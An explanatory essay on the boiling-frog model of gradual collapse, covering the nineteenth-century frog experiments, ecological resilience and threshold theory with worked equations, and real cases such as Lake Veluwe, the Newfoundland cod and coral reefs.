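# The boiling-frog model of gradual catastrophic risk: lost resilience, thresholds and collapse in complex systems

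## The boiling-frog story and the model it stands for

The boiling-frog model describes how a system can collapse after many small changes for the worse, none of which looked serious at the time. Each change slightly reduces the system's ability to recover, until an event it could once have withstood causes a collapse that is hard to reverse. The theory comes mostly from ecology, network science, safety research and philosophy. The name comes from a fable in which a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that is slowly heated does not notice the danger and dies.

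People have told the fable in support of very different causes. In 1960 the columnist Walter Trohan used it against Americans who wanted to thaw the Cold War. Survivalists told it in 1980 about the coming end of civilisation, Al Gore later told it about global warming, and libertarians have told it about the erosion of civil liberties. Because the fable fits all of these causes equally well, it is not evidence for any of them, and judging whether a particular slow change is dangerous requires facts about that change.

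### What happened to the frogs

Nineteenth-century physiologists did heat frogs gradually, though to study other questions. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the seat of the soul, showed that a frog without a brain stays put in gradually heated water. An intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C. Goltz heated the water fairly quickly, from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes, or nearly 4 °C a minute.

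In 1872, Heinzmann warmed a normal frog from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes, less than 0.2 °C a minute, and reported that it made no attempt to escape. Carl Fratscher used a slower rate in 1875. He put an uninjured frog two-thirds under water and raised the temperature from 20 °C to 38 °C over 2 hours and 16 minutes. The frog stayed and eventually stopped breathing. A second run at about the same pace ended the same way. In a third run, Fratscher warmed the water gently to 25 °C, then enlarged the flame so that the temperature rose from 26 °C to 29 °C in five minutes. This frog became very agitated and tried to escape.

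William Thompson Sedgwick, an American biologist who reviewed these experiments in 1888, attributed the contradiction to the heating rate. He concluded that even a normal frog makes no reflex movement if the heating is gradual enough, but that it does move if the heating is somewhat faster, even at a rate that could still fairly be called gradual. The popular version grew from there. Edward Wheeler Scripture wrote in his textbook *The New Psychology* (1897) that "a live frog can actually be boiled without a movement", although Fratscher's frogs had died in water no hotter than 38 °C.

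Modern biologists mostly reject the story, including the claim that a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, because the frog would die. Victor Hutchison, a University of Oklahoma zoologist who studied how amphibians respond to heat, called the legend entirely incorrect. In the tests he described, experimenters warm the water by about 2 °F (1.1 °C) a minute, and the frog grows more and more active and jumps out if it can. Biologists now have a standard way to measure the temperature at which a frog leaves. In the version described in *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use*, they warm the frog in a metal box with a lid that it can easily push aside, and record its body temperature as it leaves. According to *Environmental heterogeneity shapes physiological traits in tropical direct‐developing frogs*, a warming frog typically moves fast and jumps,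 then stays in one position as it nears the limit of what its body can stand, so stillness is not a sign of comfort.

Hutchison's rate was about nine times Fratscher's, so his result does not settle the matter. As a forum post, *Some people in the 19th century tested this*, points out, not having seen an effect at 2 °F a minute is not enough to rule it out. Later studies used slower rates, closer to Fratscher's. A São Paulo team warmed bullfrogs in a dry container at between 0.17 and 0.87 °C a minute. All 15 well-hydrated animals left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the rate did not affect the temperature at which they left. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Warkentin (2025), in *Heat-Induced Hatching*, found much the same in embryos of the red-eyed treefrog, which hatch early to escape an overheating egg. They set their heater to warm the surrounding water at either 0.39 or 0.21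 °C a minute, and the setting did not affect the temperature at which the embryos hatched.

Heinzmann's rate falls inside the São Paulo range, so there is now fairly direct evidence against his result, although the set-ups differed. Fratscher's rate, about 0.12 °C a minute, lies just below that range. His experiment is therefore the best remaining evidence for the fable, but it used only two frogs. The effect could still have a biological basis. UC Santa Barbara's *Adapting to the Heat* describes a temperature-sensing protein in cells, TRPA1, that turns on strongly when warming is fast and only weakly when it is slow. The researchers suspect that frogs have something similar.

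The animals that most clearly failed to leave were already impaired. Goltz's frog had no brain, and in the São Paulo experiment, 8 of 15 severely dehydrated bullfrogs stayed in the container and died.

Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive, metaphors be damned* grants that the metaphor works as a warning about slow dangers even though the biology fails, and the law professor Eugene Volokh took a similar view in 2003. The metaphor's value depends on how people and institutions respond to gradual change, which can be studied directly. In an experiment, Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, gave participants a subsidy for contributing to a shared good. Contributions responded strongly when the subsidy rose quickly to a substantial level, but only modestly when it rose gradually to the same level. This gives some support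 to the idea that the pace of a change affects how strongly people react to it. The support is limited because the participants were responding to a growing benefit, and people may be more alert to a growing harm.

### The basic terms, and a household in debt

The fable is also much simpler than the model. The rising heat kills the frog directly, whereas in the model a system gradually loses resilience and a separate event then makes it collapse. An ordinary household can illustrate the few terms needed to state the model properly.

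A *system* is a set of parts that affect one another enough for people to treat them as one thing, such as a lake, a bank or a family's finances. A system's *state* is its condition at a given moment. Suppose a household has £200 left each month after rent and other bills, and spends it, so it has no savings. Its state is that it pays every bill on time and owes nothing.

Now the car breaks down, and the household borrows for the repair at 2% interest a month. It puts its spare £200 a month towards the debt until the debt is gone. This is a *balancing feedback*, an effect that weakens its own cause and so restores the former state. Interest is a *reinforcing feedback*, an effect that strengthens its own cause, because unpaid interest adds to the debt and so produces more interest. At £10,000 the interest is exactly £200 a month. The household can pay off a smaller debt, but a larger one grows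 even without further bad luck. So £10,000 is the household's *threshold*, the level beyond which a system moves to a different state by its own dynamics. It also measures the household's *resilience*, the size of the disturbance that a system can take and still return to its former state.

Then the landlord raises the monthly rent by £20 every year. The rent is the *pressure*, a slowly changing influence that wears the system down. After eight rises the household has £40 to spare, and its threshold has dropped to £2,000. Each rise looked like a loss of £20 a month, but it also took away £1,000 of resilience. Yet the household's state is unchanged, since it still pays every bill and owes nothing.

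At this point the boiler fails, and a new one costs £3,000. Before the rent rises, the household would have cleared that debt in about a year and a half. Now it owes £60 a month in interest and can pay only £40, so the debt grows. The boiler is the *trigger*, the event that sets off a collapse once resilience is low. It is part of the explanation for the household's ruin, but it would be odd to call it the cause. After three years the debt has reached about £4,000 and the interest about £81 a month, so reversing two of the eight rent rises would not quite rescue the household. This is an example of *hysteresis*, which means that the pressure must fall well below the level at which the shift occurred to undo it.

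The threshold in the household debt example is easier to calculate than in most real cases. In a fishery or a political system, nobody knows the equivalent of the interest rate, and often nobody is sure that one exists. The general mathematics of thresholds follows the same pattern as the household's debt, but fewer of the values are readily available.

### Six claims

With these terms, the boiling-frog model comes apart into six claims.

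1. The degradations are many and small. This fails if one or two large steps did most of the damage.
2. People accept each degradation when it comes, because they do not notice it or because it looks tolerable on its own. Creeping normality, the habit of taking each slightly worse condition as the new normal, is one reason why they might. The claim fails if people resist the steps or repair the damage in between.
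3. Together the degradations use up resilience. This fails if the system recovers or adapts between steps, or if the steps draw on separate reserves and never add up.
4. A threshold exists. The alternative is that things get worse in proportion to the pressure, with no point at which the system's own dynamics take over.
5. A trigger then causes the collapse. This fails if the system merely stays fragile for decades, or if the pressure carries it over the threshold with no trigger at all.
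6. The collapse is hard to reverse. A blackout that engineers repair by the next morning may satisfy every other claim and still not be the kind of catastrophe that the model describes.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, so later sections test each against mathematics, experiments and real cases. A careful record of a hundred small harms supports the claim that degradations are many and small, and perhaps the claim that people accept them, but not the claim that there is a threshold. Writers who find the metaphor apt tend to treat such a record as evidence of a threshold too.

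However, the six claims are not fully independent. In the household example, interest produces both the threshold and the difficulty of getting back, so evidence for a strong reinforcing feedback makes both more likely. Multiplying the claims' separate probabilities therefore doesn't show that the whole model is improbable, though the model can't be more likely than its least likely claim.

### Four things that look like it

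Several other patterns resemble the boiling frog closely enough that people mix them up, and they call for different responses.

One is steady decline without a threshold. Suppose the household cannot borrow at all. Each rent rise leaves it £20 a month poorer, and reversing a rise would restore exactly that £20. The decline may last a long time and end badly, but the eighth rise does about as much harm as the first. Here it is reasonably safe to wait until things are bad enough to justify acting. Waiting is dangerous when there is a threshold, because the visible state gives little sign of how much resilience is left.

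A large shock can also make a healthy system collapse. A £15,000 bill in the first year would have ruined the household before the rent had risen at all. The two cases can be told apart by asking whether the same event would have done the same damage earlier. If so, the history of small worsenings explains little, and effort should go into preventing the shock. Sudden catastrophes are also easier to picture. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts a nuclear conflict, which gives discussion a clear focus even when nobody can estimate its likelihood well, with harm that builds up through many uses and decisions and may never offer such a focus. It treats these as different ways of examining risk rather than exclusive categories, since a slow build-up can contain recognisable incidents and can feed into a later catastrophe. That seems right, because every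 collapse involves some shock and some level of resilience, and cases differ in how much each explains.

People often use the frog to make slippery-slope arguments, which also start with a small step that looks harmless. A slippery-slope argument claims that one decision will make the next thing harder to refuse, so each step helps cause the next. In the boiling-frog model, the steps need not cause one another. The landlord, the energy company and the local council can each raise a charge for unrelated reasons, and the household still ends up in trouble because all three charges draw on the same £200. A slippery slope can also end in a policy the speaker dislikes without any collapse. Philosophers have also used the frog for the sorites paradox, a puzzle about vagueness that asks which grain's removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap. No sharp line seems to exist in that puzzle, whereas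 a threshold in the model is a real feature of the system, whether or not anyone knows where it is.

Finally, people sometimes know a risk and choose to run it. A household that has worked out the risks from its debts and ageing boiler, and takes a holiday anyway, does not fit the model, whose second claim is that people accept each step on its own merits without weighing the total. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell the two cases apart, and after a disaster the people who made the decisions have an interest in saying that nobody could have known. The difference matters because better measurement of the total may help people who never saw it, but will do little for people who saw it and accepted the risk. Many real cases are mixed, because one group knowingly chooses the risk and another group, with less information, bears it.

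The metaphor entered the AI debate within about a year of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), when Chace, in *on boiling frogs*, compared people who gave no thought to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities comparable to a human's) to the frog in the slowly heating water. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, used the metaphor in a sense close to that of all six claims. In her version, smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until a trigger brings irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes her wording.

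## Resilience and thresholds

Two of the model's claims, that resilience is lost and that a threshold exists, are essentially mathematical. Ecologists worked out much of the theory behind them in the 1970s, using insects, fish and grazed pasture as examples.

### Two meanings of stability

Ecologists used to call a system stable if its numbers stayed close to an equilibrium, the condition in which a system remains if nothing disturbs it. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling thought this treated two properties as one. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), he used "stability" for how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and for how little it fluctuates. He used "resilience" for how much change and disturbance a system can absorb while the relationships between its parts persist. For the household in debt, stability is how quickly it clears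 a small debt, and resilience is the largest debt it can clear.

A system can have high resilience and low stability, or the reverse. Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the forests of eastern Canada. It is extremely rare for decades, then multiplies when a run of dry years coincides with plenty of mature fir, and destroys much of that fir. This forest is very unstable if stability means returning quickly to equilibrium with little fluctuation. But the outbreaks keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and young fir grows back to feed later generations of budworm. The system had survived six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Holling also cited thirty years of Canadian survey data on forest insects, in which populations in harsh climates fluctuated more than those in mild climates but coped better with extreme years.

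A manager can see a system fluctuate but usually can't see how resilient it is. Holling feared that managing a fishery for the largest steady catch might make it more constant but less able to survive a surprise. He believed that fishing had done this to the lake trout of Lake Michigan before an invading predator, the sea lamprey, arrived, and that some other event would have wiped them out if the lamprey had not. The second claim is hard to check because we can't observe what would have happened without the lamprey.

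He proposed two ways to measure resilience. One is the width of the range of conditions from which the system returns, and the other is how much force it takes to push the system out of that range at its weakest point. He admitted that both require far more knowledge of the system than anyone will usually have, though both are easy to calculate for a simple enough model.

### One pasture, two outcomes

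A system can only jump to a different state if there is another state for it to settle in. Ecologists speak of alternative stable states when a system can persist in either of two conditions under the same outside pressure. The botanist Imanuel Noy-Meir gave one of the clearest accounts of how this can happen. Noy-Meir (1975), in *Stability of Grazing Systems*, considered a pasture with one kind of plant, one kind of animal, constant growing conditions and a farmer who keeps the herd at a fixed size. The vegetation changes at a rate equal to growth minus consumption:

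dV/dt = G(V) − c(V)H

Here V is the amount of edible vegetation, H is the number of animals per unit of land, G is the vegetation's growth and c is what each animal eats. Growth is slow when there are few leaves to catch the light, fastest at an intermediate amount of vegetation, and zero when the plants are so dense that shading stops further growth. An animal eats more as the vegetation thickens, until it is full.

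When a bad week thins thick grass, the plants shade one another less and grow faster than the animals eat them, so the grass recovers. This is a balancing feedback. If the grass is already sparse, the animals may still find nearly enough to eat their fill, but the few remaining leaves can't grow fast enough to replace what the animals eat. The grass gets thinner and grows even more slowly, which is a reinforcing feedback. Somewhere between these conditions, growth exactly equals consumption, but the balance is unstable, and a slight change in either direction gets larger. Noy-Meir called this the turning point.

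In a simple grazing model, a farmer who looks only at the animals can miss most of the pasture's loss of resilience. Let V be the amount of grass as a share of what an ungrazed pasture would carry, let growth be V(1 − V), and let each animal eat a share V/(V + 0.1) of its fill. With a herd of 0.1 (in matching units), the pasture settles at 0.90 and recovers from any thinning short of total loss. With a herd of 0.2, it settles at 0.77 and collapses if thinned below 0.13. With a herd of 0.3, it settles at 0.50 and collapses if thinned below 0.40. The margin between the settled level and the collapse threshold has shrunk from 0.90 to 0.10, yet each animal still gets 83% of its fill, compared with 90% at the start.

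In this example, the herd of 0.3 also gets the most total food from the pasture, and a herd of 0.303 eats it bare. Noy-Meir likewise concluded more generally that where there is a turning point, animal output can stay very high on the verge of collapse, only plant cover is a sensitive indicator of the danger, and the most productive stocking rate is precarious. He recommended a somewhat smaller herd and a somewhat smaller output.

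The same model doesn't always produce a collapse. If the animals' intake keeps rising in near proportion to the grass, the pasture thins out gradually as the herd grows. Roots or woody parts that the animals can't eat may save a thin pasture that would otherwise die, and a large enough reserve of them can eliminate the sudden drop. Animals that are good at finding the last of the grass make a sudden drop more likely. When Noy-Meir combined growth and intake curves that other researchers had measured on Australian and New Zealand pastures, some pairs gave a threshold but most gave a smooth decline.

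*Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states* (May, 1977) treated the problem for ecosystems more generally. In the dryland model of *Alternate stable states and threshold effects in semi-arid grazing systems* (Rietkerk and van de Koppel, 1997), a feedback between plants and soil is enough to produce two states, so the animals' appetite is not the only possible source.

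Shallow lakes are the other standard example. Underwater plants help to keep the water clear, and clear water lets in the light they need. If the water becomes murky enough to kill the plants, it loses their clearing effect and may stay murky. *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) distinguishes three ways in which an ecosystem can respond to rising pressure. The response can be smooth, steep around some critical level, or folded, which means that two stable states exist over a range of pressures. Systems of the same kind can respond differently. One lake may respond smoothly to nutrients, while another of a different depth may have a fold. A steep response and a folded one can look the same while the pressure is rising, but the difference shows when it falls again.

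Ecologists often picture resilience and thresholds as a ball in a landscape. The ball's position is the system's state, each valley is a stable state, and a hilltop separates the valleys. Beisner et al. (2003) trace two uses of the phrase "alternative stable states" to the two ways the ball can reach the next valley. Some ecologists keep the environment fixed and study what moves the ball, while others study how a changing environment reshapes the landscape. The boiling-frog model needs both, because pressure makes the valley shallower and a trigger then moves the ball.

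Curves with a fold assume that the pressure comes from outside the system, or at least changes much more slowly than the system does, as Scheffer and Carpenter point out. They therefore describe systems that people manage best when people don't adjust the pressure in response to changes. The Earth's orbit fits the assumption because it affects the vegetation of the Sahara but isn't affected by it. A farmer who sells animals as the grass thins fits it less well, because the grazing pressure then depends on the state of the grass. Noy-Meir found that removing stock whenever the vegetation reaches a set minimum generally narrows the range of herd sizes at which a crash can happen, and that a high enough minimum prevents the crash altogether.

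### A worked example

The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = x − x³ − s

where x is the state (higher is healthier), s is the pressure, and dx/dt is the speed at which the state changes. The term x is a reinforcing feedback, which drives the state further in whichever direction it already lies from zero. The term −x³ is a balancing feedback that takes over when x is far from zero and stops the state from running away. The pressure s pulls the state steadily downwards. The numbers have no units, and a negative x is simply a poor condition. It isn't a model of any particular lake or pasture, but variants of it turn up in many fields. Bertolami and Nyström (2026), in *Setting up the physical principles of resilience*, for example, start from an energy function of the same general form, in which the state is the Earth's temperature and the push comes from human activity.

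The state stops changing where x − x³ = s. With no pressure, that happens at 1, 0 and −1. If something knocks the state from 1 to 0.9, dx/dt is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, so the state climbs back. From 0.1 it also climbs towards 1, and from −0.1 it sinks towards −1. So 1 and −1 are stable, and 0 is the unstable point between them. Solving the equation for higher pressures gives the following.

| Pressure (s) | Healthy state | Unstable point | Margin between them | Height of the barrier |
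|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.082 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |

The margin is the smallest sudden disturbance that would make the system collapse, so it measures resilience. The barrier is the height of the hill above the valley floor in the landscape picture, and it corresponds to Holling's second measure.

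By the last row, the healthy state has lost a little over a third of its value and the margin has lost nearly nine tenths. The margin shrinks faster because pressure both lowers the healthy state and raises the unstable point. It also shrinks faster as the pressure rises. Raising the pressure from 0 to 0.2 removes about a third of the original margin, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.38 removes another third. Close to the threshold, the margin is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold pressure, so equal increases in pressure remove more and more of it. The household lost the same amount of resilience with every rent rise, so that example, if anything, understates the problem.

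If the same event knocks the state down by 0.5 at three levels of pressure, the outcome depends on the pressure. With no pressure, the state falls from 1 to 0.5 and recovers. At a pressure of 0.2, it falls to 0.38, which is still above the unstable point, and recovers. At 0.3, it falls to 0.29, below the unstable point at 0.34, and keeps falling to about −1.13. Scheffer and Carpenter argue that researchers too readily attribute such shifts to a hurricane or an invading species, and neglect the slow changes that made the system vulnerable to it.

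A system can also collapse without a knock, through rising pressure alone. For positive x, x − x³ peaks at 0.385, when x = 0.577. At a pressure of 0.385, the healthy state and the unstable point meet, and above it neither exists. Raising the pressure from 0.38 to 0.39, an increase of under 3%, drops the state from 0.63 to −1.16.

One reason not to read too much into this is that a loss of a third is visible. Somebody who tracked x itself would have had plenty of cause for concern well before the end, and the pasture was more deceptive only because the farmer was watching the animals. How visible a loss of resilience is depends a lot on what people measure. Scheffer and Carpenter are right that pressure can reduce resilience without affecting the equilibrium much, but what counts as "much" varies.

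The threshold and the jump depend on the reinforcing feedback, which is the first term in dx/dt = x − x³ − s. If the sign of that term is reversed, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x − x³ − s, which has only one stable state at any pressure s. As the pressure rises from 0 to 0.385, that state slides from 0 to −0.34, and it slides back when the pressure lifts. A record of rising pressure and a slowly worsening state could come from either equation. Telling them apart requires evidence about the feedback or an observed jump.

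Holling's two properties decline together in the original equation. As the pressure rises to 0.38, recovery from a small disturbance becomes about ten times slower, which is why some researchers hope to use slow recovery as a warning. This is consistent with the budworm case because Holling was comparing different systems there, while the equation follows one system as it approaches its threshold.

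### Why the way back is longer

Once the state has collapsed at a pressure of 0.39, immediately reversing the last increase doesn't restore it. At a pressure of 0.38 there is a healthy state at 0.63 again, but the system stays in the poor state at −1.15, which is also stable. Reducing the pressure to 0.2 only improves the state to −1.09. At zero pressure the state is −1, though it was 1 at that pressure before the collapse. The poor state disappears only when the pressure drops below −0.385, and then the state jumps up to about 1.15.

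One small increase in pressure pushed the system past the threshold, but the pressure must fall by about 0.77 to bring it back. This asymmetry is called hysteresis. At any pressure between −0.385 and 0.385, the system's state depends on its history as well as the pressure.

In many real cases, such as fishing, pressure can't go below zero. If the zero in the equation is a real floor of that kind, a collapsed system stays collapsed even when the pressure is removed completely, and somebody has to push the state up directly, for instance by replanting or restocking. The size of the push needed depends on the pressure at the time. At a pressure of 0.3, a downward knock of 0.45 is enough to cause the collapse, but undoing it takes a push of 1.46, more than three times as large. At zero pressure the push needed is 1, so it helps to reduce the pressure first. Noy-Meir reached a related conclusion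 about moving animals between paddocks. If the pasture is in its good state, this disturbance can only do harm, but if it is stuck in the bad one, a rest period may carry the grass back over the turning point.

The poor state has resilience too. Bertolami and Nyström point out that resilience is neither good nor bad in itself, since it helps to maintain a state whether or not anyone wants it. In the equation, the same feedback keeps the system in the healthy state at first and in the poor state after a collapse. Halving that feedback, so that the first term is 0.5x, narrows the gap between the pressure at which the system collapses and the pressure at which it recovers from 0.77 to 0.27, but it also lowers the collapse pressure from 0.385 to 0.136. A strong reinforcing feedback therefore lets a healthy system withstand more pressure but makes the damage harder to undo after a collapse. Whether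 the damage is permanent depends on how far people can reduce the pressure and how hard they can push the system towards recovery.

### Three routes across a threshold

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three ways a system can leave its state, which they call bifurcation-induced, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping. They showed each one separately in a single model of the Earth's climate. The model's only variable is the average surface temperature of an ocean-covered planet, and it includes a feedback in which a colder planet has more ice and so reflects more sunlight.

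Bifurcation-induced tipping occurs in the equation above when the pressure passes 0.385. A bifurcation is a point at which a stable state appears, disappears or stops being stable. In the climate model, the team produced this kind of tipping by dimming the incoming sunlight very slowly until the warm state vanished. It involves no trigger. The collapse may come some time after the pressure crosses the threshold, so a brief overshoot might do no lasting harm.

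In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of its healthy state while that state still exists. The pressure needn't change, and in the team's climate example it did not. Every real system has some noise, so the practical question is how long the system can be expected to last, which depends on the height of the barrier. The physicist Hendrik Kramers found an approximate formula for the average wait before random disturbances push a system out of a valley, in which the wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. If noise in the worked equation typically shifts the state by about 0.2 in one unit of time, the average wait is about 1.2 million units of time with no pressure and about 350 at a pressure of 0.2. At that point the healthy state has dropped by only 12%, and the pressure is barely halfway to the threshold.

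I don't think any other result in this theory supports the boiling-frog model so well.

Small steps lower the barrier while the state hardly changes, until an ordinary fluctuation is enough to tip the system. The formula is only approximate when the barrier is low, but the drop is so large that the error hardly matters. Given enough time, noise alone can also tip a system that nobody has degraded, but that collapse is due to chance rather than the gradual loss of resilience that the boiling-frog model describes.

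Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. The worked equation can't produce it under rising pressure, because a state that lags behind a falling equilibrium is further from the unstable point, which is the safe side. Ashwin and colleagues use a different equation,

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

in which λ is an outside condition that rises at a steady rate r, and μ is a fixed positive number. Take μ = 1. For any fixed λ there is a stable state at −λ − 1 and an unstable point at −λ + 1. The distance between them is always 2, so no value of λ is dangerous and resilience in the ordinary sense never shrinks. But as λ rises both points move, and the state has to chase the stable one. If λ rises at a rate of 0.5, the state follows about 0.3 behind. At 0.9 it trails by about 0.7. At any rate above 1 it can't settle into a steady lag at all, and if the rise goes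 on long enough, the unstable point overtakes it and the state runs away. A bowl of syrup with a ball in it behaves in much the same way: someone can slide the bowl any distance across a table if they do it slowly, but a fast enough pull leaves the ball outside.

The climate model had an equally sharp threshold. The team moved the settings that control how strongly the planet reflects sunlight from one fixed pair of values to another, varying only the speed. At a speed setting of 0.18 per year, the temperature wobbled and returned to its equilibrium, but at 0.19 it ran away from it.

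Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for a system to adjust, so the remedy is to slow the change. In the frog story, slow change is the danger because nobody reacts to it. Both can be right, since a rapid change might alarm everyone and still happen too fast for them to respond. But a change is not dangerous just because it is gradual, and someone who knows only the fable may draw the wrong lesson about pace.

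The right response therefore depends on the route to tipping. Slowing the change can prevent rate-induced tipping entirely, but it only delays the crossing of a critical level unless people use the extra time to stop the pressure from reaching that level. Where noise can cause tipping, slowing down may even be harmful, because a system held for a long time at a pressure of 0.2 or 0.3 has many more chances of being tipped by a random fluctuation. Ashwin and colleagues add that the routes can combine, and that in some systems a fast enough change avoids a collapse that a slow one would have caused.

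## Abrupt shifts and smooth declines in real systems

Equations show that slow pressure can end in an abrupt shift, but not how often it does. We can't learn the frequency from famous collapses either, because gradual declines, such as a lake getting slightly murkier every year, rarely become textbook cases. This section looks closely at a few famous cases, then at a broad search that didn't start from collapses.

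### A lake in the Netherlands

Lake Veluwe is a shallow lake, mostly one to two metres deep, that Dutch engineers created in 1957 when they reclaimed the land beside it. In the 1960s its water was clear and stoneworts, a kind of large bottom-growing algae, covered much of its bed. Sewage from nearby towns added more and more phosphorus, which feeds microscopic algae. Around 1970 the stoneworts disappeared and the water turned murky.

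In 1979 the authorities began to remove phosphorus from the sewage and flush the lake with cleaner water. Phosphorus levels fell, but the lake stayed murky through the 1980s. The stoneworts spread again only in the 1990s, after fishermen had also removed much of the bream, a fish that stirs up mud as it feeds. The plants had vanished when phosphorus rose past roughly 0.15 to 0.2 milligrams per litre, and they came back when it had fallen to about 0.1.

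This is some of the best field evidence for hysteresis, because researchers followed one lake through both decline and recovery. However, removing bream meant that two things changed during the recovery. Plants also need time to recolonise a lake bed, so a simple delay could look like hysteresis, although more than ten years is a long delay.

### The Newfoundland cod

Before the 1950s, boats off Newfoundland and Labrador generally caught fewer than 300,000 tonnes of northern cod a year. Foreign factory trawlers then pushed the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and within ten years it had fallen below 140,000. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and catches rose above 200,000 tonnes again in the 1980s. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery for a planned two years, and about 30,000 people lost their work. By then the spawning stock had fallen to around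 1% of its level in the early 1960s.

Canada reopened the commercial cod fishery in 2024 after a 32-year closure, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch. The reopening reflected both an increase in the stock and a change in how government scientists assess it. They had recently revised their model and lowered the stock size below which they consider the cod critically depleted.

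Part of the reinforcing feedback came from how people managed the stock. A catch of 200,000 tonnes takes a fifth of a stock of a million tonnes but half of a stock of 400,000, so a steady catch does more harm as the fish decline. Scientists tied quotas to the size of the stock to prevent this, but they overestimated the stock, partly because they relied on trawlers' catch rates. These rates stayed high because the trawlers kept finding the remaining shoals, much as the animals in Noy-Meir's pasture stay well fed until the grass is nearly gone.

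The cod case is weaker evidence for a threshold than the lake. Sustained overfishing will run down a stock whether or not there is a second stable state, and unusually cold water may have contributed. The slow recovery could be hysteresis, but the cod's main prey, the capelin, also crashed in the early 1990s, so the cod were not recovering under the same conditions as before. The catches of the 1960s were also very large, whereas the boiling-frog model assumes small steps.

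### Coral reefs

Corals depend on algae that live in their tissue and feed them. In unusually hot water they lose the algae and turn white (bleaching), and many die if the heat lasts. The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, an assessment by an international group of scientists, put the threshold for warm-water reefs at 1.2 °C of global warming above pre-industrial levels, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C. According to Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, the reefs are more than 99% likely to tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C without ever exceeding it.

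The 99% probability follows from the range and is not a separate finding. If the threshold almost certainly lies below 1.5 °C, then warming of 1.5 °C almost certainly crosses it, so the probability is only as reliable as the range.

In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025), reef specialists said the reefs had passed their threshold, since warming had already reached about 1.35 °C. They described tipping as a process in which an ongoing decline speeds up and different reefs respond at different times. This is a looser meaning of tipping than the one in the boiling-frog model.

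Vogt-Vincent (2026), in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, disputes the range itself. Scientists usually predict coral deaths from degree heating weeks, which multiply how far the water is above the usual temperature of the warmest month by how long the heat lasts. Water 1 °C too warm for four weeks gives a score of four, and a score of eight can mean widespread death. Climate models project scores of at least eight nearly every year by 2100, even if warming stops at 2 °C. But this calculation uses a fixed historical value for the usual temperature, which in effect assumes that corals can't adapt. Vogt-Vincent points out that corals now survive heat that killed many of them half a century ago. In models that include evolution, he and his colleagues found that reefs could begin to recover after 2050 if warming stays at 2 °C, though the world isn't on course for that and the outlook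 in the Atlantic is worse. The peer-reviewed version, Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen (2026), describes the status of coral tipping points as uncertain, which is a weaker claim than saying no threshold exists.

The latest measurements are in the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026), which draws on 21.1 million observations. Living hard coral covered an average of 30.2% of the reef surface between 1980 and 2009 and 27.3% between 2020 and 2024, a relative loss of about 9.5%. Down To Earth's *Coral bleaching events becoming more frequent, leaving reefs little time to recover* gives the uncertainty range as 4 to 14.5%. Global bleaching events beginning in 1998, 2010, 2016 and 2023 cut coral cover by about 6.5%, 9.9%, 6.6% and 8.9%, respectively. Cover grew back by about 6% between 2017 and 2019, making up most of the loss from the 2016 event.

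Manuel González Rivero, the assessment's lead author, calls this a staircase of decline in GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026). This pattern doesn't require a threshold. Heatwaves are abrupt, so the drops are too, and coral cover would decline in the same steps if reefs regrew at an unchanged pace but heatwaves came every five or six years instead of every ten. Better evidence of a threshold would be reefs that stay bare after the heat has passed, or seaweed that takes over and keeps the coral out. Seaweed cover has risen by about 45% in relative terms, but it was still only 6.8% in 2024, which GCRMN does not consider a sign of irreversible change. Coral cover fell by 43.4% in the Caribbean and rose by 16.2% in South Asia, and four of the ten regions showed no net change.

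On this evidence, it is too early to say that the world's reefs have crossed a common threshold, but that isn't very reassuring, because the heat has been rising faster than its effects can show up in surveys. GCRMN also measures the recent loss against reefs that were already badly depleted. According to Vogt-Vincent, overfishing, pollution and disease had halved coral cover by the late twentieth century.

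### A search across thousands of experiments

Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, rather than in famous cases. The meta-analyses contained 4,601 comparisons between an ecosystem under some pressure, such as fertiliser, warming, fishing or the loss of species, and a similar one without it.

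They ran three tests on each of the 36 meta-analyses. The first tested whether stronger pressure goes with different responses, which a smooth decline would also produce. It was positive in 23. The second tested whether the spread of responses changed, since beyond a threshold some systems should have tipped while others have not. It was positive in eight, but only three of those, including the effect of warming on corals, showed the pattern that a threshold would produce. The third tested whether responses fall into two clusters, one for each stable state, and was negative in all 36.

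When the researchers combined all the data, the variation did widen, but only in the top 3.5% of the range of pressures. They compared such extreme pressures to a sledgehammer, since a hard enough blow will transform any system. They concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that define safe levels of pressure.

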